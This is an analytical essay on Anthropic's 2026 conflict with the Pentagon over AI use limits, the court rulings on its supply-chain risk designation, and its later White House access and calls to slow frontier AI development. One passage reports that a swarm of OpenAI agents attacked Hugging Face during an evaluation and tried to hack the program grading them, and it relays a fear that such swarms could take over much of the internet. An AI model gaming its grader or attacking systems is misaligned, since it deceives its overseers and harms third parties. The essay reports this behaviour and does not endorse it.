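Dario Amodei negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei wrote that he based his proposals on knowledge of how the models fail and did not mean to second-guess the military. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The emails stayed polite, but the dispute was also becoming public. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, Amodei called for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and in February he discussed them with the *New York Times*. Unnamed people described the negotiations to reporters, and Hegseth said he would not employ models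 "that won't allow you to fight wars".

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said he had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. The threats were inconsistent, since the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to keep using and the second that the government needed it.

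Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. The next afternoon Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and told every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk and that no business that worked with the military could have any commercial dealings with it. On 3 March he signed two formal designations under different statutes, and Anthropic received the letters the next day.

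### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

Within hours of Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI said that it had agreed to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI accepted their use for all lawful purposes, but said that it had red lines much like Anthropic's, against mass domestic surveillance and against directing autonomous weapons. It said that it would uphold them differently from Anthropic, by running its models only in the cloud and not on devices in the field, keeping control of its own safety filters, and keeping OpenAI staff with clearances involved.

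The contract wording that OpenAI published relied heavily on existing law and policy. For example, it barred OpenAI's system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already required human control. Critics pointed out that this left much to the government. In early March, OpenAI added a clause prohibiting the intentional use of its system for domestic surveillance of Americans.

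In a memo to his staff that soon leaked, Amodei called the agreement's safety layer "safety theater". He was not neutral, having just lost the business to a rival, but filters do have an obvious weakness. A filter can block a request to plan a massacre, but it often cannot determine whether the names on a list belong to Americans or why an officer wants them sorted.

OpenAI is the best available comparison for Anthropic because both companies said they opposed the same two uses. OpenAI even said publicly that the government should not designate Anthropic. Yet OpenAI gained classified work after signing the Pentagon's term, while Anthropic lost it after refusing. This suggests that accepting the term mattered more than sharing the Pentagon's opinions. Other circumstances may also have helped OpenAI, which had not spent two months arguing with the Pentagon in public and made its deal on an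 evening when the Pentagon badly needed a replacement.

### Judge Lin's finding of retaliation

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. The two designations rested on separate legal authorities, according to Anthropic's (2026) opening brief to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Lin heard the challenges to the designation under section 3252 of the law governing the armed forces and to Trump's and Hegseth's announcements. On 26 March she issued a preliminary injunction, an order suspending the measures until she could decide the case. The Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* (2026) quoted her rejecting the "Orwellian notion" that disagreement could make an American company a potential saboteur. Lin (2026) specified that the Pentagon did not have to use Claude and could change suppliers.

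On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims without a trial, because the important facts were not in dispute. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same without that speech, but Lin held that it had not proved this.

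Much of her evidence came from the officials' own words. In his announcement, Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "arrogance", its "sanctimonious rhetoric" and its "ideology". The Pentagon's whole written case for the section 3252 designation was a four-page memorandum by Michael, dated one business day after Hegseth ordered it. Michael wrote that a manageable business negotiation had become an unacceptable threat, partly because Anthropic had acted in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Before that week, the Pentagon had recorded no supply-chain concern about Anthropic.

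Lin also gave weight to the timing, since the punishment came the day after Amodei's public refusal. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Hegseth had set the deadline two days before Amodei's statement and would have had a reason to act on 27 February even if Amodei had refused privately. Hegseth also made his threat conditional on the contract term, and did not offer to relent if Amodei stopped giving interviews.

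The breadth of the measures is harder to explain as a buyer's decision. A ministry that cannot agree terms with a supplier can switch to another without stopping the Federal Housing Finance Agency from using Claude or forbidding a company that makes army boots from using it for its accounts. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute had allowed Hegseth to order the wider boycott.

The ultimatum also fits badly with the stated fear of sabotage. Someone planning to corrupt military software would readily sign a contract promising not to, yet Hegseth was ready to drop the matter if Anthropic signed. In court, the government said it feared secret changes to Claude regardless of its contractual rights. The security argument was therefore probably a pretext, as Lin found. That alone doesn't show whether officials wanted to break a supplier's resistance or silence a critic, but their language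 suggests both.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued against Lin's judgment on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when the supplier of an essential system keeps control over lawful military uses. That objection is reasonable for the Pentagon's own systems, but it does not justify the ban at the housing agency.

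### The D.C. Circuit and reliability

The D.C. Circuit considered only the other designation, under section 4713, which comes from a 2018 law on federal supply-chain security. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation during the case. In the order, reproduced in the Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the judges named Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for Hegseth's decision. MeriTalk reported that they weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference with the military's AI supply during a war. Anthropic had told Lin that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 alone.

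On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Its ruling differed from Lin's partly because the two statutes are worded differently. Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. Section 4713 covers "any person" who may do such things or "otherwise manipulate" a product. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas held for the majority that training Claude not to perform certain tasks manipulated it, whether or not the developer meant any harm.

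Katsas's main concern was reliability. He noted that Claude had refused some tasks from government users, and that a dispute over its use in an overseas military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes his worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage" because Anthropic could enforce its contract through training. He rejected the retaliation claim because, in his view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential term, regardless of what the company had said about AI policy.

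Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her view, Congress wrote the law with threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries in mind, not an American company that openly built safety limits into its product. She wrote that under the majority's reading, a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

Her objection exposes a difficulty in the reliability argument. Every AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and OpenAI had publicly kept control of filters that could also block a request at a bad moment. If the ability to make a model refuse were enough to justify a designation, the Pentagon could designate any of its AI suppliers. The majority could answer that a company that has accepted all lawful uses has no contractual limit left to enforce. That distinction is sensible, but it depends much less on how a company's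 product works than on what the company has agreed to and how far officials trust it.

### The facts behind the two rulings

The courts interpreted two incidents differently. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Michael said that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the military operation when talking to a software contractor. Lin found no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop that use, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that he had no objection to it.

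A meeting on 4 December 2025 gave Michael a better reason to worry. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to a red line. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, but an officer facing an incoming missile would not see it as one.

Anthropic could not have switched Claude off during such an attack. It gave undisputed evidence that it cannot see, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon and its contractors test every new version first. Michael warned on 17 March that Anthropic might interfere during an operation, but a week later he wrote only about the danger of tampering in updates. The D.C. Circuit's concern about training still applies, because a developer shapes a model before delivery even if it cannot change it afterwards.

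Testing may not remove the risk either. To use invented figures, if a model wrongly refused one in 10,000 requests of some rare kind, a test of 1,000 such requests would miss the fault about 90 per cent of the time. But a rival's model could have the same fault. The government conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect, so the only remaining question was whether Anthropic could be trusted.

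The two rulings conflict on the motive, but they conflict less than the headlines suggested because they dealt with different measures.

| Measure | What it covered | Outcome in court | Which account it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's order, 27 February | All federal agencies | Lin found it retaliatory | Punishing a critic |
| Hegseth's boycott, 27 February | Any business between Anthropic and military contractors | Lin found it unlawful | Punishing a critic |
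| Section 3252 designation, 3 March | Supplies for the Pentagon's national security systems | Lin set it aside | Disputed |
| Section 4713 designation, 3 March | Pentagon systems and contractors' work for the Pentagon | The D.C. Circuit upheld it, 2–1 | Closer to a buyer's decision |

Even the last measure does more than end purchases, because it labels the supplier a risk and binds other companies. But a buyer that wants a product out of its systems has some reason to stop its contractors from bringing it back in. Both courts' decisions leave the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. Most likely, Anthropic lost the contract because it refused the Pentagon's terms, and the public quarrel then led officials to punish it well beyond what ending the contract required.

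On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. Anthropic argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covered every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. It also objected that the majority had excused the Pentagon's procedural failings as harmless, reasoning that hearing from Anthropic first would not have changed Hegseth's decision. Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, summarised the wider warning that American companies would risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

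The government opposed the rehearing request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That argument is hard to reconcile with the number of outsiders who took part. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists supporting briefs from technology trade associations, civil liberties groups, former senior national security officials, and a group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers. The former officials and officers had spent their careers serving the Pentagon's aims, so siding with Anthropic did not require hostility to the military.

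### Evidence that the military still wanted Claude

On 2 March, Michael wrote that Anthropic was an unacceptable national security threat. On the morning of 4 March, he emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

The Pentagon also gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, and Hegseth said Anthropic would keep providing its services in the meantime. Some delay is normal when an organisation replaces software. The National Law Review notes that Anthropic was the first leading AI developer to put models on classified government networks, so the Pentagon had more to replace than it would have had with a newcomer. Even so, it is strange to keep using a system for six months if its maker might soon sabotage it.

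In April Anthropic began offering Mythos, a new model, to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity work, and the White House was soon discussing it with Amodei. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had started to deploy it. The section 4713 designation was still in force. When Lin considered the matter in August, the government had offered no evidence to explain why it would work on such projects with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

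The Pentagon wanted Anthropic's product but objected to the conditions, as buyers often do. Being hard to replace did not protect Anthropic as it had once protected Sakharov, possibly because Hegseth believed he had substitutes, and OpenAI gave him one the same day. Anthropic's limits were nearly two years old by then, which fits the pattern of an indispensable supplier losing its protection once a rival arrives.

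### A supplier's refusal and an adviser's dissent

Rabi and Fermi called the hydrogen bomb evil, but their advice left Truman free to build it. Anthropic's refusal limited Hegseth, because he could not have used Claude for a forbidden purpose without breaking the contract. The closest equivalent among the weapons scientists would be a designer who agreed to work on a bomb only if the air force promised never to drop it on a city. Marshal Nedelin's reply to Sakharov's toast suggests that officers would have rejected that condition.

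Anthropic also advised the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons on its own, the kind of technical judgement governments have long sought from experts. It could have given that advice, signed the contract and left the decision to the Pentagon. Amodei might have answered that anyone who expects a machine to kill the wrong people should not supply it and hope the customer listens. That is a serious moral argument, but an adviser who refuses to supply the machine is doing more than advising.

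Anthropic's own history helps to separate the two. It kept its Pentagon agreement while campaigning publicly against chip exports, but lost its standing there within days of its final refusal. The comparison is imperfect because the Pentagon did not set chip policy, but it supports the same conclusion as the comparison between Anthropic and OpenAI.

The case is therefore a poor test of the claim that lasting access requires agreement. It shows a patron choosing the supplier that accepted its terms, as almost anyone would have expected. It could support the strong form of the claim only if agreeing with a patron includes letting the patron use one's work as it likes. That definition may be realistic for a company that sells a product, but it would not fit JASON or the General Advisory Committee, whose members could say no without withholding anything.

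The wider punishment is more relevant to advice, because officials cited Anthropic's public criticism as one reason for it. At a hearing, Lin asked whether the government could lawfully cancel a contract solely to stop criticism of the President, and its lawyer would not answer yes or no. A contractor might reasonably conclude that it was safer to stay silent. More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers contacted it with worries about the government's measures. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared the same treatment, and 38 people working at major AI companies warned that the measures would discourage professional debate about AI's risks.

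Those warnings are predictions, and the people who made them were speaking up at the time. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed their own brief supporting Anthropic. Their employers had more to lose than they did, and it would be very hard to find out whether either company has since withheld doubts about a military project.

Anthropic may also have had some influence by refusing. Its refusal started a national argument about surveillance and autonomous weapons, and within days the Pentagon had accepted OpenAI's additional clause on the surveillance of Americans. Parnell had already said that the department had no wish to conduct such surveillance, so it may have given up nothing by accepting the clause. Whether the clause binds the Pentagon will become clear only if officials want to do something that their lawyers call lawful but OpenAI says the contract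 forbids. OpenAI would then have to give way or refuse, and Anthropic's treatment indicates what might happen if it refused.

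## White House access while advising a slower pace

The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic kept the rest of the government away from the company only briefly. In April 2026, less than two months after Trump told every agency to stop using Claude, White House officials were talking to Dario Amodei about Claude Mythos Preview because of its cyber abilities. By the end of September, Trump had invited Amodei to a private dinner. Two weeks before the dinner, Amodei had publicly urged governments and companies to slow AI development, and Trump had rejected the idea.

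### From export restrictions to "back on the right side"

Relations worsened again in June, when the Commerce Department temporarily required Anthropic to seek approval before letting foreign nationals use its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They improved days later, when Trump met Amodei at the G7 summit and afterwards said that he no longer saw the company as a national security threat. Constantin (2026), in *Trump says he no longer views Anthropic as a national security threat*, quotes him as saying that it had "behaved very responsibly", and reports that he might ease the restrictions.

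On 1 September an interviewer asked Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, whether he trusted Amodei. "They've done what we asked," he replied. "They're back on the right side." *Lutnick* (Curi, 2026) gives much of the credit for repairing relations to Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder who had spoken several times with Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The next day Lutnick introduced Brown to ministers from the G20 countries, and Brown told them he loved a post by Trump praising data centres.

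In the memo that leaked in March, Amodei had told his staff that the administration disliked Anthropic partly because the company had neither donated to Trump nor flattered him. Brown's compliment was a change in manner but not much of a change in position, because Anthropic had been asking for more power plants and faster permits since March 2025. In his answer, Lutnick came close to being an official who stated the strong form of the claim, but he was talking about a company that had done as it was told, rather than an adviser who had said what he wanted to hear.

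Anthropic's advice was becoming less welcome. Its requests had grown milder between 2023 and 2025, but its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, proposed that federal law require frontier developers to test their models, publish regular reports on their risks and use independent evaluators. In an essay the same month, Amodei wrote that safety advocates had settled for transparency laws, chip controls and better data on jobs because most policymakers had wanted a laissez-faire approach. He now called those measures insufficient. He came close to admitting that advocates had adapted their advice, although he described them as adjusting to the political mood rather than protecting their own access.

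### The call for a slower pace

Eleven days after Lutnick's interview, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers had to improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI was doing more of the work of building the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, which had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. His second was an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation and tried to hack into the program that was grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm that was more capable but no better behaved could take over much of the internet.

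He also explained why he had not wanted a slowdown in 2023. Researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones of that time, so developers would have had little use for the extra time. He thought that this had changed, and that an extra year or two spent on making models safe could greatly reduce the risk. In his earlier arguments for a wide American lead, he had not explained what the time was for or how many months of the lead he would give up. In the essay he explained the purpose but still did not give a number of months.

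Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of ongoing access its employees have, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Trump objected three times in three days, according to *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (Scribner, 2026). He told reporters in Ireland that "negative forces" were exaggerating the danger and that whoever won AI would win. On 14 September he wrote that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and that only China was happy about it. *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that he also said his administration had already stopped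 Anthropic from doing bad, or potentially bad, things.

David Sacks, by then co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, had a better argument. WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) quotes him telling Amodei and Sam Altman to "go ahead" and slow down, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He suspected they wanted to limit their liability for a damaging cyberattack. A company can delay its own model, and Anthropic soon did. But a developer that slows down alone mostly loses customers to its competitors, and companies that agree to hold back their products may break competition law. Amodei had acknowledged that some kinds of coordination were legally difficult and would need the government's support, so he did need permission for those.

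Despite all this, Trump invited Amodei to dine privately on September 27, after Amodei missed a state dinner late that month because of a scheduling conflict. Axios described the private dinner as their first one-on-one meeting. That same week, Trump's allies were circulating talking points about Amodei's links to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. One senior official said that months earlier some had advised against a meeting because Amodei was "a little too weird" for Trump. CBS News' *Trump had private dinner with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* confirmed the dinner.

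### The accord and the November proposals

On 29 September, two days after the dinner, Anthropic and five other companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. At a meeting on 3 December, the White House and the companies set deadlines for carrying it out, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists. By the end of 2026, each company was to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how it would stop its models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, each was to have minimum standards for its internal controls and aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

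The accord resembles Amodei's first step, as he said. But an auditor a company hires may see much less than an evaluator who works inside it with an employee's access. Even the companies that promised such access may not have fully delivered it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi praised Anthropic and OpenAI for letting evaluators in but thought both had held back because they also had intellectual property to protect.

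Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, turned his advice into an outline for a federal law. He still thought that stopping AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits were great and he believed that AI could be built safely. The outline has five principles:

- **Risk assessment.** A developer would have to assess the dangers of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before selling it, and would have to disclose serious incidents.
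- **Testing and auditing.** A government agency, or private organisations that it licensed, would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a model's release, its internal use or its training, subject to a defined procedure.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer would have to admit them, much as banks admit supervisors.
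- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.
- **Pacing.** An agency would set safety and security requirements for each level of capability and block models that reached the level without meeting them, even if they posed no imminent danger.

The speed limit works by temporarily denying developers the help of their newest model. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company needs 180 days to build a successor with its old model's help and 90 days with the new one's. If it has to wait 60 days to use the new model, it does a third of the work in that time and the rest in another 60 days, so it finishes in 120 days instead of 90. If the new model instead made the work ten times as fast as the old one did, the successor would take 18 days without a wait and 72 with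 one. The rule therefore has little effect while AI gives modest help, but a large effect if self-improvement starts to accelerate rapidly.

Anthropic said it would try a 14-day wait, which would add only 7 days in the first of these examples. That example is fairly realistic, because METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The company made a larger sacrifice when it postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January and used the time to move staff to safety work and fix more than 18,000 security problems. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks very substantial when American developers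 are rarely more than a few months apart. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research continued during the delay and would make up part of the lost time.

Amodei paired caution at home with limits on China, as he had before the Senate in 2023. Infocom, a Greek technology site, reports that he asked Congress to pass three bipartisan bills on chip controls as part of the annual defence bill, and to cut off China's remote access to data centres. He wanted federal safety rules to set a minimum that states could exceed, and companies to remain liable for harm even when they had followed those rules.

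Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote that Amodei's proposals had met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Sacks had already attacked compulsory testing before release. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him in August calling one such plan "a DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicting that China would win while models waited to be tested. The left also objected. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to outlaw AI too powerful for humans to control, which made Amodei's plan look moderate.

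The plan also has a weakness, as Anthropic's own history shows. It would let an agency block a developer's models, and Amodei named the Commerce Department's testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, as a suitable one. In early November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials there had recently been told to answer informally to a White House office. If the White House can direct the testers, a president could use that power against a developer that had annoyed him, as Trump and Hegseth had used other powers in February. A defined procedure and the courts would offer some protection, but Anthropic has had mixed results in court.

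### What the administration did with the advice

| Anthropic's advice | What the administration had done by early December 2026 | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|
| Make safety testing mandatory | Completed a voluntary testing framework in August and kept it unpublished | Weak, since officials had their own security reasons |
| Slow the pace of development | Rejected the idea; no deadline set under the accord limits the pace | None |
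| Put outside evaluators in every frontier company | Agreed with six companies that each would hire an external auditor | Some, but the request had other supporters |
| Tighten chip controls on China | Approved about two dozen Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 or assemble servers with it, then closed a loophole in November | Little, since a scandal at Nvidia came first |
| Seek safety talks with China | Agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents | Unclear |

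Testing is the hardest row to judge because little of the framework is public. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration had finalised it in August without releasing it. The White House later refused to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the result a "de facto" licensing system and noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered. After the June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a developer might well hesitate before declining to volunteer. Anthropic may therefore have got something like the testing it wanted, but without published rules that would let anyone check it or hold officials to it.

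The accord is the most plausible example of Amodei's influence. He proposed outside evaluators on 12 September, and 17 days later six companies had agreed with the government on a weaker version. The dinner probably had little to do with it, because Axios had already reported that Trump would meet the companies' leaders on the 29th. The attack on Hugging Face had alarmed many people besides Amodei, and Altman and Elon Musk had both endorsed his concerns. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, had said on television that he wanted technology companies, rather than Congress, to take the lead on safety. The accord suited that preference. It adopted the part of Amodei's plan that companies could carry out themselves and left out the parts that would have bound them or the government.

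On chips, the administration mostly did the opposite of what Anthropic advised. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites licensing records showing that by 11 May the administration had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had yet shipped. On 16 November the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. This was two weeks before Amodei's essay and during a political scandal over Nvidia's dealings with China. Anthropic's long campaign may have made the remedy easier for officials to find, but the scandal prompted them to act.

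### OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia

OpenAI is again the nearest comparison. In September its advice was close to Anthropic's. Altman said he agreed with Amodei and would delay OpenAI's own share listing until at least 2027 because of safety concerns. OpenAI also promised to admit embedded evaluators. On 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass humans. Trump did not shut them out either, and Altman had been at his side during the state dinner.

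OpenAI and Anthropic had courted Trump differently. Altman gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund and stood beside him in January 2025 to announce a huge data-centre project. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to a political committee that supports Trump. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group backing candidates who favour AI regulation. OpenAI had steadier access during the year. Its outreach may have helped, and so may its acceptance of the Pentagon's terms. By autumn both companies had access to Trump, so a large donation in support of him was evidently not required.

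Meta had been much more hostile to regulation. It refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for AI in July 2025, and set up political committees to support state candidates who favored light regulation of the industry. It had also given $1 million to the inauguration fund. Meta signed the same accord as Anthropic and attended the same meeting in December. The White House presumably invited both companies for what they made, since their advice was very different.

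Nvidia's influence contrasts more sharply with Anthropic's. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied for months for permission to sell the H200 to China, and Trump agreed. When Huang resigned in November over the scandal, Trump directly lobbied the board to reinstate him, and it did. Trump may have done so because Huang had persuaded him about chips, or because both men already wanted American chips to dominate the world market. Either way, Nvidia got a policy it had asked for, while Anthropic, which by then also had access, did not get the ban it wanted.

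### Why the access returned

The value of Anthropic's models best explains how the thaw began. It ensured that officials would deal with the company, but not that they would be friendly. Officials wanted to discuss Mythos Preview in April, when Anthropic had made no concession to the Pentagon and was suing the government. But a model that is good at cyberattacks also frightens people, and in June the government reacted by restricting access to it.

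The company's compliance may explain its White House access over the summer. Trump praised its behaviour in June, and Lutnick said he trusted it because it was obedient. Curi's account suggests that Brown's manner also helped. Compliance cannot easily explain the dinner, because by then Amodei had returned to public dissent and Trump had spent three days attacking his position. Trump may distinguish between defying an order, which he punishes, and giving advice he dislikes, which he can ignore. That distinction would also fit the Pentagon dispute.

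Anthropic's size is a weaker explanation. The company raised $81.3 billion in its November share listing, the largest in history, and Trump praised it afterwards, but by then he had already met Amodei twice and signed the accord with him. Size may have made a lasting boycott costly, but it did not stop Trump from banning the company from the government two weeks after investors valued it at $380 billion in February.

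Public opinion explains the accord better than it explains the earlier thaw. Voters were worried about jobs, children and data centres, and AI had become a liability for Trump before the elections on 3 November. A signing ceremony five weeks before the vote let him show that he was acting, and having Amodei, the industry's best-known worrier about AI, among the signatories helped. Thomson had seen the White House use its own doubters about Vietnam in much the same way. Amodei continued to speak out afterwards, although his November essay praised the White House for the hotline with China.

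The Democrats won both houses of Congress in those elections, and more than half of voters told an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. These results came too late to explain the dinner or the accord, though politicians may have expected them from earlier polls. They matter more for what Congress does next. Parks (2026), in *Dario Amodei renews call for AI guardrails with second public essay*, expected AI legislation to reach a decisive stage in the new Congress. By November Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was already reworking a bill so that it would override only weaker state laws and require audits of recursive self-improvement, both close to what Amodei wanted. If such a bill passes, Anthropic's advice may have more effect through Congress than through dinners with Trump.

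It is too early to know whether the November essay damaged Anthropic's standing. The company was at the White House three days after Amodei published it, but officials had invited every signatory of the accord. A better test will come if the new Congress takes up a bill that would let an agency block models, Amodei testifies for it and Trump threatens a veto. If Anthropic then loses its invitations while OpenAI stays quiet about the bill and keeps its own, there will be a much stronger case that the government chooses advisers who agree with it. If both companies support the bill and only Anthropic loses access, old grudges or OpenAI's donations would be more likely causes.

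The other explanations lead to different predictions. If the models' value matters most, Anthropic should lose access when a rival offers equally good cyber tools, even if Anthropic has said nothing new. If compliance matters most, it should lose access the next time it contests an order like the one in June, however useful its models are. A steep fall in Anthropic's share price would test whether its size matters. If Trump was mainly worried about the November elections, the White House should lose interest in the accord now that the elections are over. The companies' first deadline for hiring auditors is 31 December 2026, and officials will have to decide what to do about any company that misses it.
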